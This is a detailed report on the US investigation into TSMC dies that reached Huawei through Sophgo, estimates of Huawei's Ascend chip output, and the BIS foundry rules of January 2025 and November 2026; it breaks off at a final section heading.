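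The government can generally impose civil penalties for export violations without proving that the exporter knew it was breaking the rules, a standard called strict liability. A foundry that ships a controlled chip to China without a licence can be fined even if its customer lied about the chip. The Justice Department handles criminal cases, which require a wilful violation. For example, it has taken the lead in investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting AI chips. Public reports describe the TSMC case only as a Commerce Department investigation.

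TSMC's descriptions of its legal risk have moved toward the second kind of case. In its 2024 annual report, TSMC warned that business partners, or third parties intent on circumvention, might divert its chips. In the 2025 edition, it added that export controls often depend on features of a chip that a foundry "may not be able to verify independently", and that it "could be found in violation" if a customer's product turned out to need a licence that TSMC did not have. The change may reflect the questions investigators were asking, or simply the January 2025 foundry rule, which raised the same problem for every large order.

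### How heavy a penalty

Lennart Heim, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, made the main argument against TSMC in the Reuters story. He said TSMC should not have made an AI design for a company based in China, especially when the chips might be diverted to a firm such as Huawei. His argument applies even if nobody at TSMC recognized the design as Huawei's, provided TSMC could tell it was a large AI die. TSMC probably could, since it makes Nvidia's AI dies.

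Deterrence is another argument for a heavy penalty. Huawei obtained nearly three million advanced dies, by Heim's estimate, that the 2020 rule was meant to deny it. If TSMC could treat the penalty as a routine expense, other foundries would have little reason to question a profitable order. Even $1 billion is a little over 1% of TSMC's 2024 revenue of about $90 billion. Jeffrey Kessler, who took charge of US export controls in March 2025, had called the reports of TSMC chips reaching Huawei "a huge concern" at his nomination hearing. After Applied Materials paid the maximum for far smaller sales, a light fine for TSMC would also be harder to explain to American companies.

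In TSMC's defence, a foundry normally sees little of what happens to its chips. The Taipei Times pointed out that chips TSMC makes for one company very often end up in another company's devices, as when Xiaomi builds phones around processors from Qualcomm or MediaTek, so a die in another company's product is not suspicious in itself. This answers the charge that TSMC should have traced the dies to Huawei. It is a much weaker reply to Heim's point, because the licence requirement for China did not depend on the final user.

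TSMC's difficulty in checking a chip's performance is a better defence. BIS acknowledged the problem in January 2025, when it wrote a rule presuming that chips made for unvetted designers are restricted. TSMC could argue that BIS told foundries not to rely on customers' figures only after the Sophgo dies had shipped. Under strict liability this might not clear TSMC, but it is a reason to set the fine well below the maximum. The defence depends on what speed Sophgo declared and whether that speed was believable for a die of that size. It would be much weaker if TSMC's engineers had reason to doubt the figures and did not ask about them.

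TSMC also reported the matter to the authorities and stopped the shipments, and BIS's penalty guidelines generally treat voluntary disclosure as a reason for leniency. A maximum fine would discourage other foundries from reporting suspicious orders. But TSMC reportedly acted after TechInsights had warned it and was about to publish, so the credit it deserves depends partly on whether it would have found the match on its own.

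The remaining arguments for the government to settle cheaply or wait are practical and have no bearing on whether TSMC broke the rules. The United States depends on TSMC for its own AI chips, and in March 2025 the company announced another $100 billion of investment there, including five new facilities. In January 2026 Washington reached a trade agreement with Taiwan that gives preferential tariff treatment to Taiwanese chipmakers that invest in US factories. A fine also would not recover any of the dies.

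### The case as of December 2026

As of December 2026, more than two years after the teardown, no charge, settlement or closure of the TSMC investigation has been made public. TSMC's latest account is in its 2025 annual report, which covers events up to March 2026. In almost the same words as a year earlier, TSMC wrote that it had been cooperating with the authorities' requests for information and documents since October 2024.

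The department has continued to license other TSMC business. When TSMC's standing permission to bring US-controlled equipment into its factory in Nanjing, China, expired in December 2025, the department replaced it with an annual licence. It will have to decide each year whether to renew that licence, whatever happens in the Sophgo case.

The department may still be pursuing the matter despite the lack of public news. It sends proposed charging letters to companies privately, so TSMC could have received one already. The government generally has five years from a violation to seek a civil penalty, so it would have until 2028 or 2029 for dies shipped in 2023 and 2024.

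## How many TSMC dies Huawei obtained and what became of them

TSMC knows how many dies it shipped to Sophgo, and the Commerce Department very probably does too, because TSMC has been giving it documents since October 2024. Neither has published the number. Public figures from analysts and unnamed officials range from "more than 2 million" to about 3 million.

### The public estimates

In March 2025, Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, published *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. He cited unnamed government officials who said that TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies and that Huawei now held all of them. He also cited a Taiwanese official who had told the New York Times that the chips "ended up in the hands of Huawei".

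Lennart Heim's estimate of the number of chips matching Sophgo's design came out a month later, in the Reuters story about a possible penalty for TSMC. Taiwan News reported it as up to 3 million, and TrendForce's *TSMC Could Face $1B+ Penalty in U.S. Probe* (2025) as nearly 3 million. Heim thought these chips had likely reached Huawei. The news reports did not explain how he arrived at the number.

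In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, published on 16 April 2025, SemiAnalysis put the total at 2.9 million dies and the value of the order at about $500 million of 7 nm wafers bought through Sophgo (Patel, Nishball and Xie, 2025). By September, the firm was giving the total as "more than 2.9M" in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025).

These three figures can't be treated as independent measurements. Heim commented on a draft of Allen's paper, so each may have known the other's figure. SemiAnalysis published its number about a week after Reuters published Heim's. Its $500 million order value is exactly half the $1 billion penalty Reuters had reported, and the maximum penalty is twice the value of the sales. Patel and colleagues mention the penalty right after the order value, so they may have worked backwards from the penalty. They also wrote that TSMC "is being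 fined", although no penalty had been announced, and compared the fine with TSMC's profit even though the legal formula uses the value of the transactions.

Later sources mostly repeat SemiAnalysis. Bloomberg attributed the 2.9 million figure to SemiAnalysis in October 2025, and Epoch AI (2026), a research institute that tracks AI hardware, gives the same $500 million figure for the order.

The officials' figure of "more than 2 million" dies is the most likely to rest on TSMC's own records. It is a lower bound, so it doesn't conflict with 2.9 million. Some coverage treated it as an upper bound. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* changed it to "as many as two million", and its headline called the dies chips, although a 910C uses two dies.

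### From $500 million to 2.9 million dies

The order value and the die count can be checked against each other using the number of dies that fit on a wafer, the wafer price and the yield.

The number of dies per wafer is the easiest figure to establish. CSIS gives the area of the 910B's compute die as 665.61 mm², which matches the die Kurnalsalts photographed, and estimates that roughly 80 fit on a wafer. With the allowances CSET used for the original Ascend 910 (0.1 mm between dies and 3 mm of unusable rim), the same number fit if four dies meet at the centre of the wafer, and 85 fit if a single die sits there.

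TSMC's price to Sophgo is not public, so this estimate assumes $10,000 a wafer. At that price, $500 million buys 50,000 wafers, which carry 4 million candidate dies at 80 per wafer. Getting 2.9 million good dies from them would require a yield of 72.5%, and each good die would have cost about $172. With 85 candidate dies per wafer, the required yield falls to 68%.

The table shows how the result moves with the price and the yield, at 80 dies per wafer.

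| Assumed price per wafer | Wafers for $500 million | Good dies at 40% yield | At 60% yield | At 80% yield | Yield needed for 2.9 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 62,500 | 2.0 million | 3.0 million | 4.0 million | 58% |
| $10,000 | 50,000 | 1.6 million | 2.4 million | 3.2 million | 72.5% |
| $12,000 | 41,700 | 1.3 million | 2.0 million | 2.7 million | 87% |

If wafers cost more than about $13,800 each, even a perfect yield would not give 2.9 million dies. A larger order would lower the yield needed, and the order may have been larger, since Reuters reported a penalty of $1 billion "or more". A $600 million order at $10,000 a wafer would need a yield of 60%.

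A 72.5% yield seems plausible, although CSIS reports that about 41.5% of dies had no defects when Nvidia moved its processors to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020. At that rate, 50,000 wafers would have given Huawei only 1.7 million dies. But TSMC had several more years of practice by the time of the Sophgo orders, and Huawei could use imperfect dies, since it sells 910B models with as few as 20 of the 25 cores active.

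Yields on smaller chips also indicate that the assumed yield of 72.5% on a 666 mm² die is high but plausible. Yield falls roughly exponentially with area, so the same process would yield about 94% on a 137 mm² phone processor. CSIS puts the yield of Apple's A12, a phone processor from the same TSMC generation, at over 90%.

However, the calculation can't confirm the 2.9 million figure. At $10,000 a wafer and a 50% yield, which are also plausible, the same $500 million would buy 2 million good dies. Because the price and the yield are both unknown, the order value is compatible with any figure in the published range.

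An industry source told CSIS that about 16 of the 80 dies on an SMIC wafer were fully functional, a yield of 20%. At that rate, SMIC would have needed about 181,000 wafers to match the order's 2.9 million dies. CSIS put SMIC's 7 nm output at 20,000 wafers a month, so this would have taken the whole line about nine months, leaving no capacity for phone chips.

The Financial Times had reported a yield of roughly 40%, which would halve the time. CSIS's sources said that number was wrong, and Allen suggested the newspaper's sources might have counted partly working dies. If so, 40% may be the fairer figure to compare with TSMC's 72.5%, because the 2.9 million dies presumably include partly working ones too.

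### The Ascend 910C teardowns

The Ascend 910C packages two 910B dies as one chip, and Huawei began shipping it in volume in 2025. TechInsights announced on 25 August that it had completed its first analyses of the chip, and Bloomberg reported the results in October in *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025). TechInsights had examined multiple samples and concluded that TSMC made the compute dies. The memory was HBM2E, an older generation, from Samsung in one sample and SK Hynix in another.

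Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis had made a broader claim in April, that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired 910Bs and 910Cs and every one contained TSMC dies. Nobody has said how many chips that was. If half of all Ascends had contained SMIC dies, five chips chosen at random would all have contained TSMC dies only about 3% of the time. Even a handful of teardowns would therefore be decent evidence that most Ascends contained TSMC dies, though the evidence is weaker if the samples came from the same early batch or the same reseller.

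TSMC's reply to a teardown of the 910C implies that it was still making the compute dies until October 2024, although some accounts date the TSMC parts to before the 2020 cut-off, as heise online had thought possible for the 910B. Bloomberg reported that TSMC said the dies appeared to be the ones TechInsights had analyzed in October 2024 rather than newer ones, and added: "Shipments and manufacturing of that chip have been halted since then."

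TSMC had little reason to volunteer this if it were untrue, because explaining the dies as stock sold legally before the cut-off would have been much less awkward. The 910B's redesign, first documented in 2022, also fits the later date.

Sources differ on the years of the shipments and, slightly, on Sophgo's role. Moolenaar's letter gave 2023 and 2024, while Epoch AI places the purchase in 2024 alone. Bloomberg wrote that Sophgo had not disclosed that it would resell the dies to Huawei, which implies that it did resell them, though Sophgo denies this.

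The history of the memory is less clear. "Older" refers to the generation of the HBM, not to when Huawei bought it. SK Hynix said it ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it had no business relationship with the organisations named in the US rules. Bloomberg found it unclear when and how Huawei had obtained either company's parts.

### Why a stock of dies does not become chips at once

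Huawei could receive dies faster than it used them, because bare dies can be stored and each finished chip also needs a fixed amount of HBM. Epoch AI gives 64 GB for the 910B, 128 GB for the two-die 910C, and 16 GB for each HBM stack that Chinese firms had stockpiled. Both chips therefore need four stacks per compute die, and 2.9 million dies would need 11.6 million stacks.

Huawei had several months to buy high-bandwidth memory (HBM) before the US restricted sales to China. According to CSIS, news of the planned controls leaked in August 2024, but they did not arrive until December. Patel and colleagues estimate that China procured 13 million HBM stacks in all. They say Samsung supplied 11.4 million of those directly, including 7 million in the month between the announcement of the controls on 2 December and the compliance deadline. In their account, Samsung's Chinese customers passed the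 memory on to Huawei, which would fit Samsung's statement that it does not deal with Huawei.

Thirteen million stacks would be enough for 3.25 million compute dies, slightly more than the TSMC stock. But other Chinese chip designers also wanted HBM. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of the stacks went to Huawei, and those 10.4 million stacks would be enough for only 2.6 million dies. On that assumption, Huawei had too little memory for its TSMC dies, even without counting any dies made by SMIC.

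Huawei then loses some compute dies and memory stacks in packaging. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, while Epoch AI assumes 80%. When a package fails, Huawei may lose two good compute dies and eight memory stacks with it. At a 75% yield, 2.9 million dies make about 1.09 million 910Cs, compared with 1.45 million if every package worked.

Published conversions often leave out this loss. Patel and colleagues wrote in April that the dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, which would use exactly 2.9 million dies with none wasted. 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs* gives 1.4 to 1.5 million 910Cs on the same basis.

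Since the December 2024 controls, Huawei has had two ways to get more HBM, one of which is smuggling. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis alleged that CoAsia Electronics, Samsung's HBM distributor for Greater China, supplied memory to Faraday, a chip design-service company. Faraday allegedly had the memory packaged next to a cheap 16 nm die, because the controls on bare HBM did not cover chips that contained it. They said buyers in China could then melt the solder and recover the memory. SemiAnalysis believes the trade stopped after it drew attention to the two companies. Epoch AI tried to estimate the quantities from the rise in both companies' monthly revenue, assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte, but warned that the result was highly speculative.

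The other source is Chinese production, mainly at CXMT, the country's leading memory maker. Patel and colleagues expected it to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Those chips would use at most 600,000 compute dies, not counting packaging losses. At that pace, using a million stored TSMC dies would take well over a year, even if SMIC made no dies for the 910C.

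As evidence that memory is the limit, SemiAnalysis noted that Beijing asked Washington in the 2025 trade talks to relax the controls on HBM but did not ask for more access to TSMC or for lithography machines. This is suggestive, though Beijing may have left out requests it expected Washington to refuse. Huawei's product plans are better evidence. In 2026 it split its new chip, the Ascend 950, into two versions. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Ascend roadmap backed by in-house HBM*, both use Huawei's own HBM. Epoch AI thinks the first version, the 950PR, probably does not use HBM at all, because it has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C and, in a purported photograph, its memory sits too far from the compute dies for HBM. If Epoch AI is right, Huawei accepted slower memory to keep production going.

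### How many Ascend chips Huawei has made

Estimates of Huawei's Ascend chip output in 2025 differ by a factor of four. The lowest comes from Jeffrey Kessler, the head of US export controls, who told members of Congress in June 2025 that Huawei would make at most 200,000 that year.

| Source | Year | Ascend chips |
|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025 | 2025 | at most 200,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2024 | 507,000, mostly 910Bs |
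| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 2025 | 805,000, including 653,000 910Cs |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2025 | 800,000 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 2026 | 1.5 million |

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark". Their number for 2024 is close to the half million that commentators expected at the time. Epoch AI agrees with them on 2025, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis's estimates elsewhere in its model. Epoch AI's 2026 figure is somewhat better supported, because the Wall Street Journal reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million.

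The department may have counted only chips with Chinese-made dies, leaving out those Huawei was assembling from the TSMC stock, which would reconcile the numbers. According to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Lennart Heim on the Nvidia-Huawei gap* (2025), Heim used the 200,000 figure in an argument about China's capacity to make its own chips, which fits this reading.

The arithmetic is also consistent with this reading. At CSIS's yield, 200,000 910Cs need 25,000 SMIC wafers before packaging losses, which is little more than a month of SMIC's 7 nm output in late 2024. According to SemiAnalysis, SMIC gave only a small part of its capacity to Ascend dies at the time because phone processors made better business sense. The reading is still a guess, and the department may have estimated too low.

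### SMIC's share and what remains of the stock

SMIC began increasing production of 910B dies in the third quarter of 2024, according to 3DTested. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis still attributed the "vast majority" of 910Bs and 910Cs to TSMC. In September, Patel and colleagues wrote that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the TSMC dies.

Their figures for SMIC are inconsistent. In one passage they expected it to make enough dies in 2025 for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs. In another, they estimated that Huawei could have made 1.175 million chips that year from all its sources if memory had not run short, which is fewer than SMIC's dies alone would have supplied. They also wrote that 20,000 SMIC wafers a month could produce "millions" of Ascend dies a month. That many wafers can hold at most about 1.7 million dies of this size, so they probably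 meant a year.

Adding up the dies in finished chips gives a rough check that doesn't depend on SMIC's figures. SemiAnalysis's figure of 507,000 chips for 2024 implies between 0.5 and 0.8 million dies, depending on how many were 910Cs. Its figure of 805,000 chips for 2025 implies about 1.5 million dies, if every chip that wasn't a 910C was a 910B. Allowing for the loss of a fifth of packages, Huawei used 2.5 to 2.8 million dies in the two years. If all of them came from TSMC, between 0.1 and 0.4 million of the original 2.9 million were left at the end of 2025.

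Huawei seems to have planned to use more dies than that. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make another 430,000 910Cs in 2026 from its remaining foreign memory. Those would take about 1.1 million dies, allowing for packaging losses. SMIC would have to supply the difference of roughly 0.6 to 0.9 million dies, either in 2026 or earlier, if its dies went into previous chips and left more TSMC dies for 2026.

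SMIC's minimum share of all 910B-type dies through 2026 would then be 18 to 25%, but it would be 43 to 48% if Huawei received 2 million TSMC dies instead of 2.9 million.

| Assumed TSMC stock | Dies needed, 2024 to 2026 | Minimum from SMIC | SMIC's minimum share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 million | 3.5 to 3.8 million | 0.6 to 0.9 million | 18 to 25% |
| 2 million | 3.5 to 3.8 million | 1.5 to 1.8 million | 43 to 48% |

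These shares combine estimates from two organisations and assume that Huawei used every TSMC die, so their accuracy depends on the underlying output figures. If the official figure of 200,000 chips had covered all of Huawei's production in 2025, most of the stock would still have been in storage at the end of the year.

Huawei's current Ascend chips rely less on the TSMC dies, which fit only the 910B and 910C. The Ascend 950 has two smaller compute dies of about 400 mm² each. Epoch AI states that SMIC makes them on its N+3 process, and suggests that Huawei chose the smaller size to improve yield. In Epoch AI's breakdown for 2026, 1.07 million of the 1.5 million Ascends are 950s. If SMIC makes all the 950s, it supplies at least 71% of the year's chips.

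The attribution to SMIC is somewhat uncertain. Tom's Hardware noted that Huawei had not disclosed which foundry makes the 950. Analysts have again inferred that it is SMIC because Huawei is barred from TSMC, and they got the 910B wrong by the same reasoning. The inference is safer now that TSMC is under much closer scrutiny, but a teardown of the 950 would be better evidence than the export rules.

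There is no public count of the TSMC dies Huawei still holds. In September 2025, SemiAnalysis expected them to run out within nine months, by about June 2026. Epoch AI assumes Huawei uses up its foreign stock during 2026. Both are forecasts, and Epoch AI's calculation tracks memory rather than dies.

Huawei's stocks of TSMC dies and HBM need not run out together. To estimate how much HBM was left at the start of 2026, Epoch AI subtracts the 7.6 million stacks Huawei used in late 2024 and 2025, including packaging losses, from its total of 10.4 million. The remaining 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's estimate reaches 430,000 only because it assumes that some of the 2025 chips used smuggled memory, which left more of the older stock.

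If less memory was smuggled, Huawei may have run out of suitable memory with several hundred thousand compute dies still unused. It may also have run out of dies first, though SMIC can make more 910B dies and Huawei can't easily replace the Samsung memory. If 910C production stops, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether the dies are gone.

### Allegations of other proxy orders

Public reports have tied only Sophgo to a matching Ascend order. In April 2025, Patel and colleagues mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers through another firm, but said they could not verify it.

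By September SemiAnalysis was more definite, but about different products. Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed TSMC was making two kinds of chip for Huawei through shell companies, the switch chips that connect the Ascends in Huawei's largest servers and the Kunpeng 930, a data-centre processor that they said used TSMC's 5 nm process. They claimed "ample evidence" that the practice continued but named no shell company or order.

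Neither product is an AI chip, so the alleged production would not directly add to the count of Ascend dies. It would still affect Ascend output, because each switch or processor made at TSMC frees SMIC capacity for other chips. SemiAnalysis makes the same point about Oppo and Xiaomi, which can legally have their phone processors made at TSMC and so do not compete with Huawei for SMIC's wafers.

TSMC's October 2025 statement doesn't settle the matter. The part about halted production concerns the 910B die. TSMC also repeated that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020, but it had said the same in October 2024, when its dies were already in Huawei's chips.

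## The US rules for foundries, January 2025 to November 2026

The Commerce Department's November 2024 letter bound only TSMC. Two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule for every company that makes or packages advanced chips under US jurisdiction. This foundry due diligence rule took effect on 16 January 2025, the same day as the Sophgo listing, and companies had to comply from 31 January. Items stayed exempt if, in the previous twelve months, BIS had excused them from a licence requirement imposed by notice, as in letters like TSMC's.

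### From a warning sign to a presumption

Since October 2023, BIS had given foundries "red flags" for spotting AI chips that customers had misdescribed. A seller who sees a red flag must investigate before shipping, and go to BIS if doubts remain. Red Flag 19 applied to items with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, whatever performance the customer claimed.

BIS found two gaps in this. The flag gave no guidance on chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors, though these could still exceed the performance limits. A foundry also can't see the finished product if another company does the packaging, so a customer could order a die just under 50 billion transistors and have someone else build it into a package that exceeded the limits.

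The Sophgo orders suggest another gap in the rules. The die had up to about 59 billion transistors, by the estimate below, which is over the limit. But TSMC apparently shipped it without HBM, which Huawei obtained separately, so on a literal reading the die lacked one of the two features. A careful foundry would still have asked why a Chinese customer needed such a large die.

The January 2025 rule replaced the warning sign with a presumption about "applicable advanced logic integrated circuits". These are logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) made on the 16/14 nm node or a finer one, or with non-planar transistors such as the fin-shaped ones described earlier. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, BIS presumes that the chip falls under 3A090.a, the US control list's entry for the most powerful AI chips, and that it was designed for data centres. Unless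 the company can overcome the presumption, it needs a licence to ship the chip to any country or to transfer it to someone else within the same country.

The presumption does not cover chips already built into servers and certain other computers. It therefore applies mainly when a foundry delivers its output to the designer or a packaging company, as TSMC did with the dies Sophgo ordered.

### Overcoming the presumption by who designed the chip

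One way out depends on who designed the chip. BIS published a list of approved designers that began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Broadcom, Boeing and the payments company Block. To join, a designer applies to BIS, and a committee of officials from several departments weighs its compliance record, its ability to prevent diversion, and its relationships with US and foreign companies. The committee also considers whether it needs to inspect the company in person.

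Companies headquartered in Macau or Country Group D:5, or with an ultimate parent there, cannot join. D:5 is the group of countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that a clean record would not be enough, because such companies may face heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

BIS also created a lighter status, the authorized designer, for companies it had not yet vetted. A designer qualified if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or in country group A:1 or A:5, which consist largely of US allies and partners, had no parent in Macau or D:5, and agreed to give the foundry information for BIS. Under the rule as issued, the status became temporary from 13 April 2026: a designer would also have to apply for approval, and would lose its authorized status 180 days after applying. Law firms still described authorized designers as a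 working category in late 2026.

As a condition of the lighter status, the foundry must report on authorized designers every quarter. Each report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, and lists the category 3A090.a chips the foundry sold during the quarter, with product names, model numbers if known, and quantities. The first report covered 31 January to 30 April 2025 and was due on 31 May. BIS put the duty on foundries because very few foundries can make such chips, while there are many designers and packaging companies.

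The foundry must also send BIS a completed vetting form. Its questions cover whether the designer is a genuine business, whether any party to the deal appears on a US screening list, whether the final destination is a freight forwarder, and whether anyone seems to be overpaying. Any unresolved concern counts as a red flag.

Foundries do not have to file these reports on approved designers, so a government using the reports as a record of compute would miss Nvidia and most other large American designers.

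### Overcoming it by transistor count

A chip from any other designer could still overcome the presumption if the company that packaged it attested that the finished package's "aggregated approximated transistor count" was below 30 billion. That company had to be either the foundry itself, packaging the chip outside Macau and the D:5 countries, or one of 24 approved packaging companies, including TSMC, Samsung, Intel and Taiwan's ASE. For packages without HBM, the rule raises the limit to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029.

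The Bureau of Industry and Security defines the "approximated transistor count" of a die as its transistor density multiplied by its area. The density is the number of transistors that *can* be fabricated per square millimetre on the process node used. Two dies of the same area from the same node therefore get the same count, even if one is half wiring and the other is full of logic.

The rule writes node-adjusted area accounting into law. It multiplies the die's area by a factor set by the process node, and the customer supplies neither number. The foundry knows the node, and the packaging company can check the transistor count with the foundry. Outside analysts did not have this information when they took the 910B for an SMIC chip.

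The table estimates transistor counts for several pieces of silicon using Jones's figure of 89 million transistors per square millimetre, a reasonable density for a 7 nm-class process. TSMC's N7+ may be somewhat denser, which would raise the counts.

| Silicon | Area | Count at 89 million per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| Phone processor the size of the Kirin 9000s | 107 mm² | 9.5 billion |
| Half of an Ascend 910B compute die | 333 mm² | 29.6 billion |
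| Original Ascend 910 compute die | 456 mm² | 40.6 billion |
| Ascend 910B compute die | 666 mm² | 59.2 billion |
| Ascend 910C, two compute dies | 1,331 mm² | 118.5 billion |

The 910B's die is at about twice the limit. It would pass only if the density were below 45 million transistors per square millimetre, half of Jones's figure. The formula can therefore test whether one large die is over a threshold even with quite large errors in the density. A running total of a country's compute has no such margin, because every error in the factor carries directly into the total.

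BIS applied the limit to the whole package because a designer can divide a large chip into smaller dies. Three dies with a combined area equal to the 910B's would have about 20 billion transistors each, so each die would be under the limit but the package would exceed it. It also matters who does the packaging, because if BIS doesn't trust the company that assembles the dies, nobody reliable can confirm how many went in.

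If the rule had been in force earlier, Sophgo's order would have needed a licence. Sophgo is Chinese, so it could not have been an approved or authorized chip designer. Its dies were also over the transistor limit. Unnamed industry sources say that dies from proxy orders are usually packaged in China, and if Sophgo's were, no trusted company could have vouched for them anyway.

### Half a 910B would have passed

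BIS thought it "very unlikely" that a package below the limit would contain an advanced AI chip, which seems optimistic given the Ascend figures. Huawei rates the top 910B at a TPP of 6,400. A chip with half the area and half the cores would have a TPP of about 3,200 and a transistor count of 29.6 billion, just under the limit, and it could use HBM.

A half-sized version of the 910B would be below the main control threshold of 4,800 TPP. However, the 2023 controls also place a chip in category 3A090.a if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its performance density (TPP divided by die area) is at least 5.92. The half-sized chip would have the same performance density as the 910B, about 9.6, so it would still be controlled. Two of them would match the peak speed of a 910B.

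An attestation would not have made this chip legal to export to China without a licence. Overcoming the presumption only means that BIS no longer assumes the chip is controlled. If its actual performance puts it in category 3A090.a, it still needs a licence. But the foundry would again be judging that performance from what the customer said, which is the problem the rule was meant to solve.

World Journal's *美祭新出口管制 台積特定晶片暫停銷陸 三星同步喊卡* relayed a Financial Times report that some Chinese designers used this route, ordering high-performance chips through packaging companies. According to the report, the packaging companies confirmed that the products were not controlled AI chips, and TSMC or Samsung then made them. The report did not establish how many of the chips exceeded the limits.

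### Eighteen months of legal doubt

The foundry rule depended partly on the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's plan for a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which BIS had filed a few days earlier. The foundry rule presumed that a chip belonged to category 3A090.a, but the AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for such chips in every country.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would replace it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, it was unclear from then on which parts of the rule remained valid, particularly those that had codified earlier BIS guidance. BIS later clarified that certain older controls on advanced chips were still in effect, but it did not formally withdraw the AI Diffusion Rule until November 2026.

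The uncertainty mattered more for proxy orders than for direct shipments to China, because AI chips going there had needed a licence since 2022. A front company can ask for delivery in Taiwan, Malaysia or anywhere else with a packaging industry, then move the dies to China. The worldwide licence requirement covered that first delivery wherever it went. Without it, a foundry could presume that a die was a controlled AI chip and still be unsure whether it needed a licence to send the die to Malaysia.

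Several exceptions in the AI Diffusion Rule let some chips ship without a licence. The foundry rule limited two of these exceptions to chips from approved or authorized designers. In November 2026, BIS abolished one of the two and kept the other, which covers shipments for developing and producing chips.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 BIS released an interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*. It took effect three days later, with comments open until 19 January 2027. Most of the attention went to its controls on data centres outside China that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Suppliers need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre providing Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP in total, the equivalent of 1,875 top-rated 910Bs.

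The foundry provisions make two changes. First, BIS closed the transistor-count route to designers that are located in Country Groups D:1, D:4 or D:5, or have an ultimate parent there. These designers can no longer overcome the presumption with an attestation from the foundry or an approved packaging company. The three groups cover countries that raise national security or missile proliferation concerns for the United States, or are under its arms embargo. Second, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), BIS created a separate licence requirement for category 3A090.a chips from any designer that is neither approved nor authorized, whatever the destination. This appears to restore the worldwide reach of the foundry rules, which had become doubtful in May 2025, and that reach no longer depends on the AI Diffusion Rule.

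Published accounts differ on which countries the first change covers. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026), citing the rule's preamble, mentions only the three country groups. The National Law Review article adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, to which the same rule extends licence requirements for AI chips. The longer list is more likely to be right, because the National Law Review article gives it twice in a detailed account of the foundry provisions, while the other is a short news item. For proxy orders, the difference matters most in Singapore, where two of the 16 companies that BIS listed along with Sophgo were located.

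The table summarizes the position on the longer list.

| Designer | Way out of the presumption, January 2025 | Way out since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved or authorized | Designer's status | Designer's status |
| China or another D:5 country | Transistor count | None, so a licence is needed |
| D:1 or D:4 country outside D:5, not approved | Transistor count | None until BIS approves the designer |
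| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, not approved | Transistor count | None until BIS approves the designer |
| Any other country, neither approved nor authorized | Transistor count | Transistor count |

The rules affect some designers from countries friendly to the United States. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), by the American law firm Holland & Knight, singles out Israel. Israeli designers of advanced chips cannot become authorized because Israel is outside the qualifying groups, so those without approved status face immediate disruption.

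The same rule also addresses proxy buying. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now maintains that this always included exports on behalf of such an entity, for example when it was the direct or indirect purchaser, even if the goods went to somebody else. On this reading, supplying these chips to a front company outside China that was ordering for a Chinese buyer would have required a licence since 2023. BIS advised companies that had broken the requirement to report themselves. Its reading may not survive a legal challenge. Morrison Foerster calls the related claims that BIS made about past data centre deals "significant but contestable".

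### Shipments on hold

TSMC and Samsung stopped some deliveries almost at once, according to press reports that neither company has confirmed. The Financial Times reported on 19 November that both had told Chinese customers they would suspend shipments of certain processors while they applied for US licences. The suspension included chips for consumer electronics, and TSMC makes phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. TSMC did not respond to the newspaper, and Samsung declined to comment. Exame's *TSMC e Samsung suspendem entregas à China* (2026), a Brazilian report based on the same story, names Baidu's AI chip unit, Kunlun, as one of Samsung's Chinese customers.

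Nikkei Asia reported that TSMC was also holding shipments to designers outside China while it checked whether they complied. Both accounts may be true, since a foundry has to establish where each designer and its ultimate parent are before it knows which rules apply. Nobody has published how many shipments were held or for how long.

Some of the coverage misidentified what was new in the November rule. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, emphasized that the rules covered chips on the 16 nm and 14 nm nodes, which are about ten years old, and that foundries could no longer rely on customers' specifications. Both had been true since January 2025. The Vanguard USA quotes the November rule as saying that foundries "must presume" that logic chips on the 16/14 nm node or below are controlled, which closely follows the earlier text. Previously, most phone and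 television chips could avoid this presumption on the basis of transistor count. The November rule removed that option for Chinese designers, so the presumption began to affect ordinary products.

### Judging the customer or judging the chip

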